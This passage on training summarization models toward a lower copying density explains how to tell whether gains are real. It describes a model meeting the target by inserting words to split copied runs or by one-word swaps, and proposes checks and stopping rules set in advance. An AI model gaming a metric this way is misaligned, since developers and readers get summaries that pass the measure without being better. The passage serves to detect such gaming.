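Another way to test whether the density target is achieving its purpose is to take the summaries that meet the requested level, remove the inserted words that split copied runs, and recompute the density. If 30 per cent of summaries comply after imitation alone and 85 per cent after further training, but only 35 per cent still comply once the insertions are removed, then nearly all the improvement came from splitting up copied text. The same check would also catch one-word swaps if it joined the copied runs on either side of each gap.

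At that point, another ban isn't worth adding. The developer can repair the measure and train again. If the total number of breaks still doesn't fall, or if readers rate the summaries no better than those from the same model without a density target, the developer should drop the target. It is best to set these conditions before seeing any results, because the developer could otherwise keep finding new words to ban.

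The decision also depends on why someone wanted less copying. A publisher with a firm limit on verbatim text may accept some loss of quality to meet it. A teacher who wants examples of good paraphrase doesn't need low density in itself. The teacher would do better to ask a current language model to restate the article, then check the result for accuracy and use density only as a rough diagnostic. It can also help to have people choose among several candidate summaries, as in the experiments of Ladhak and colleagues.
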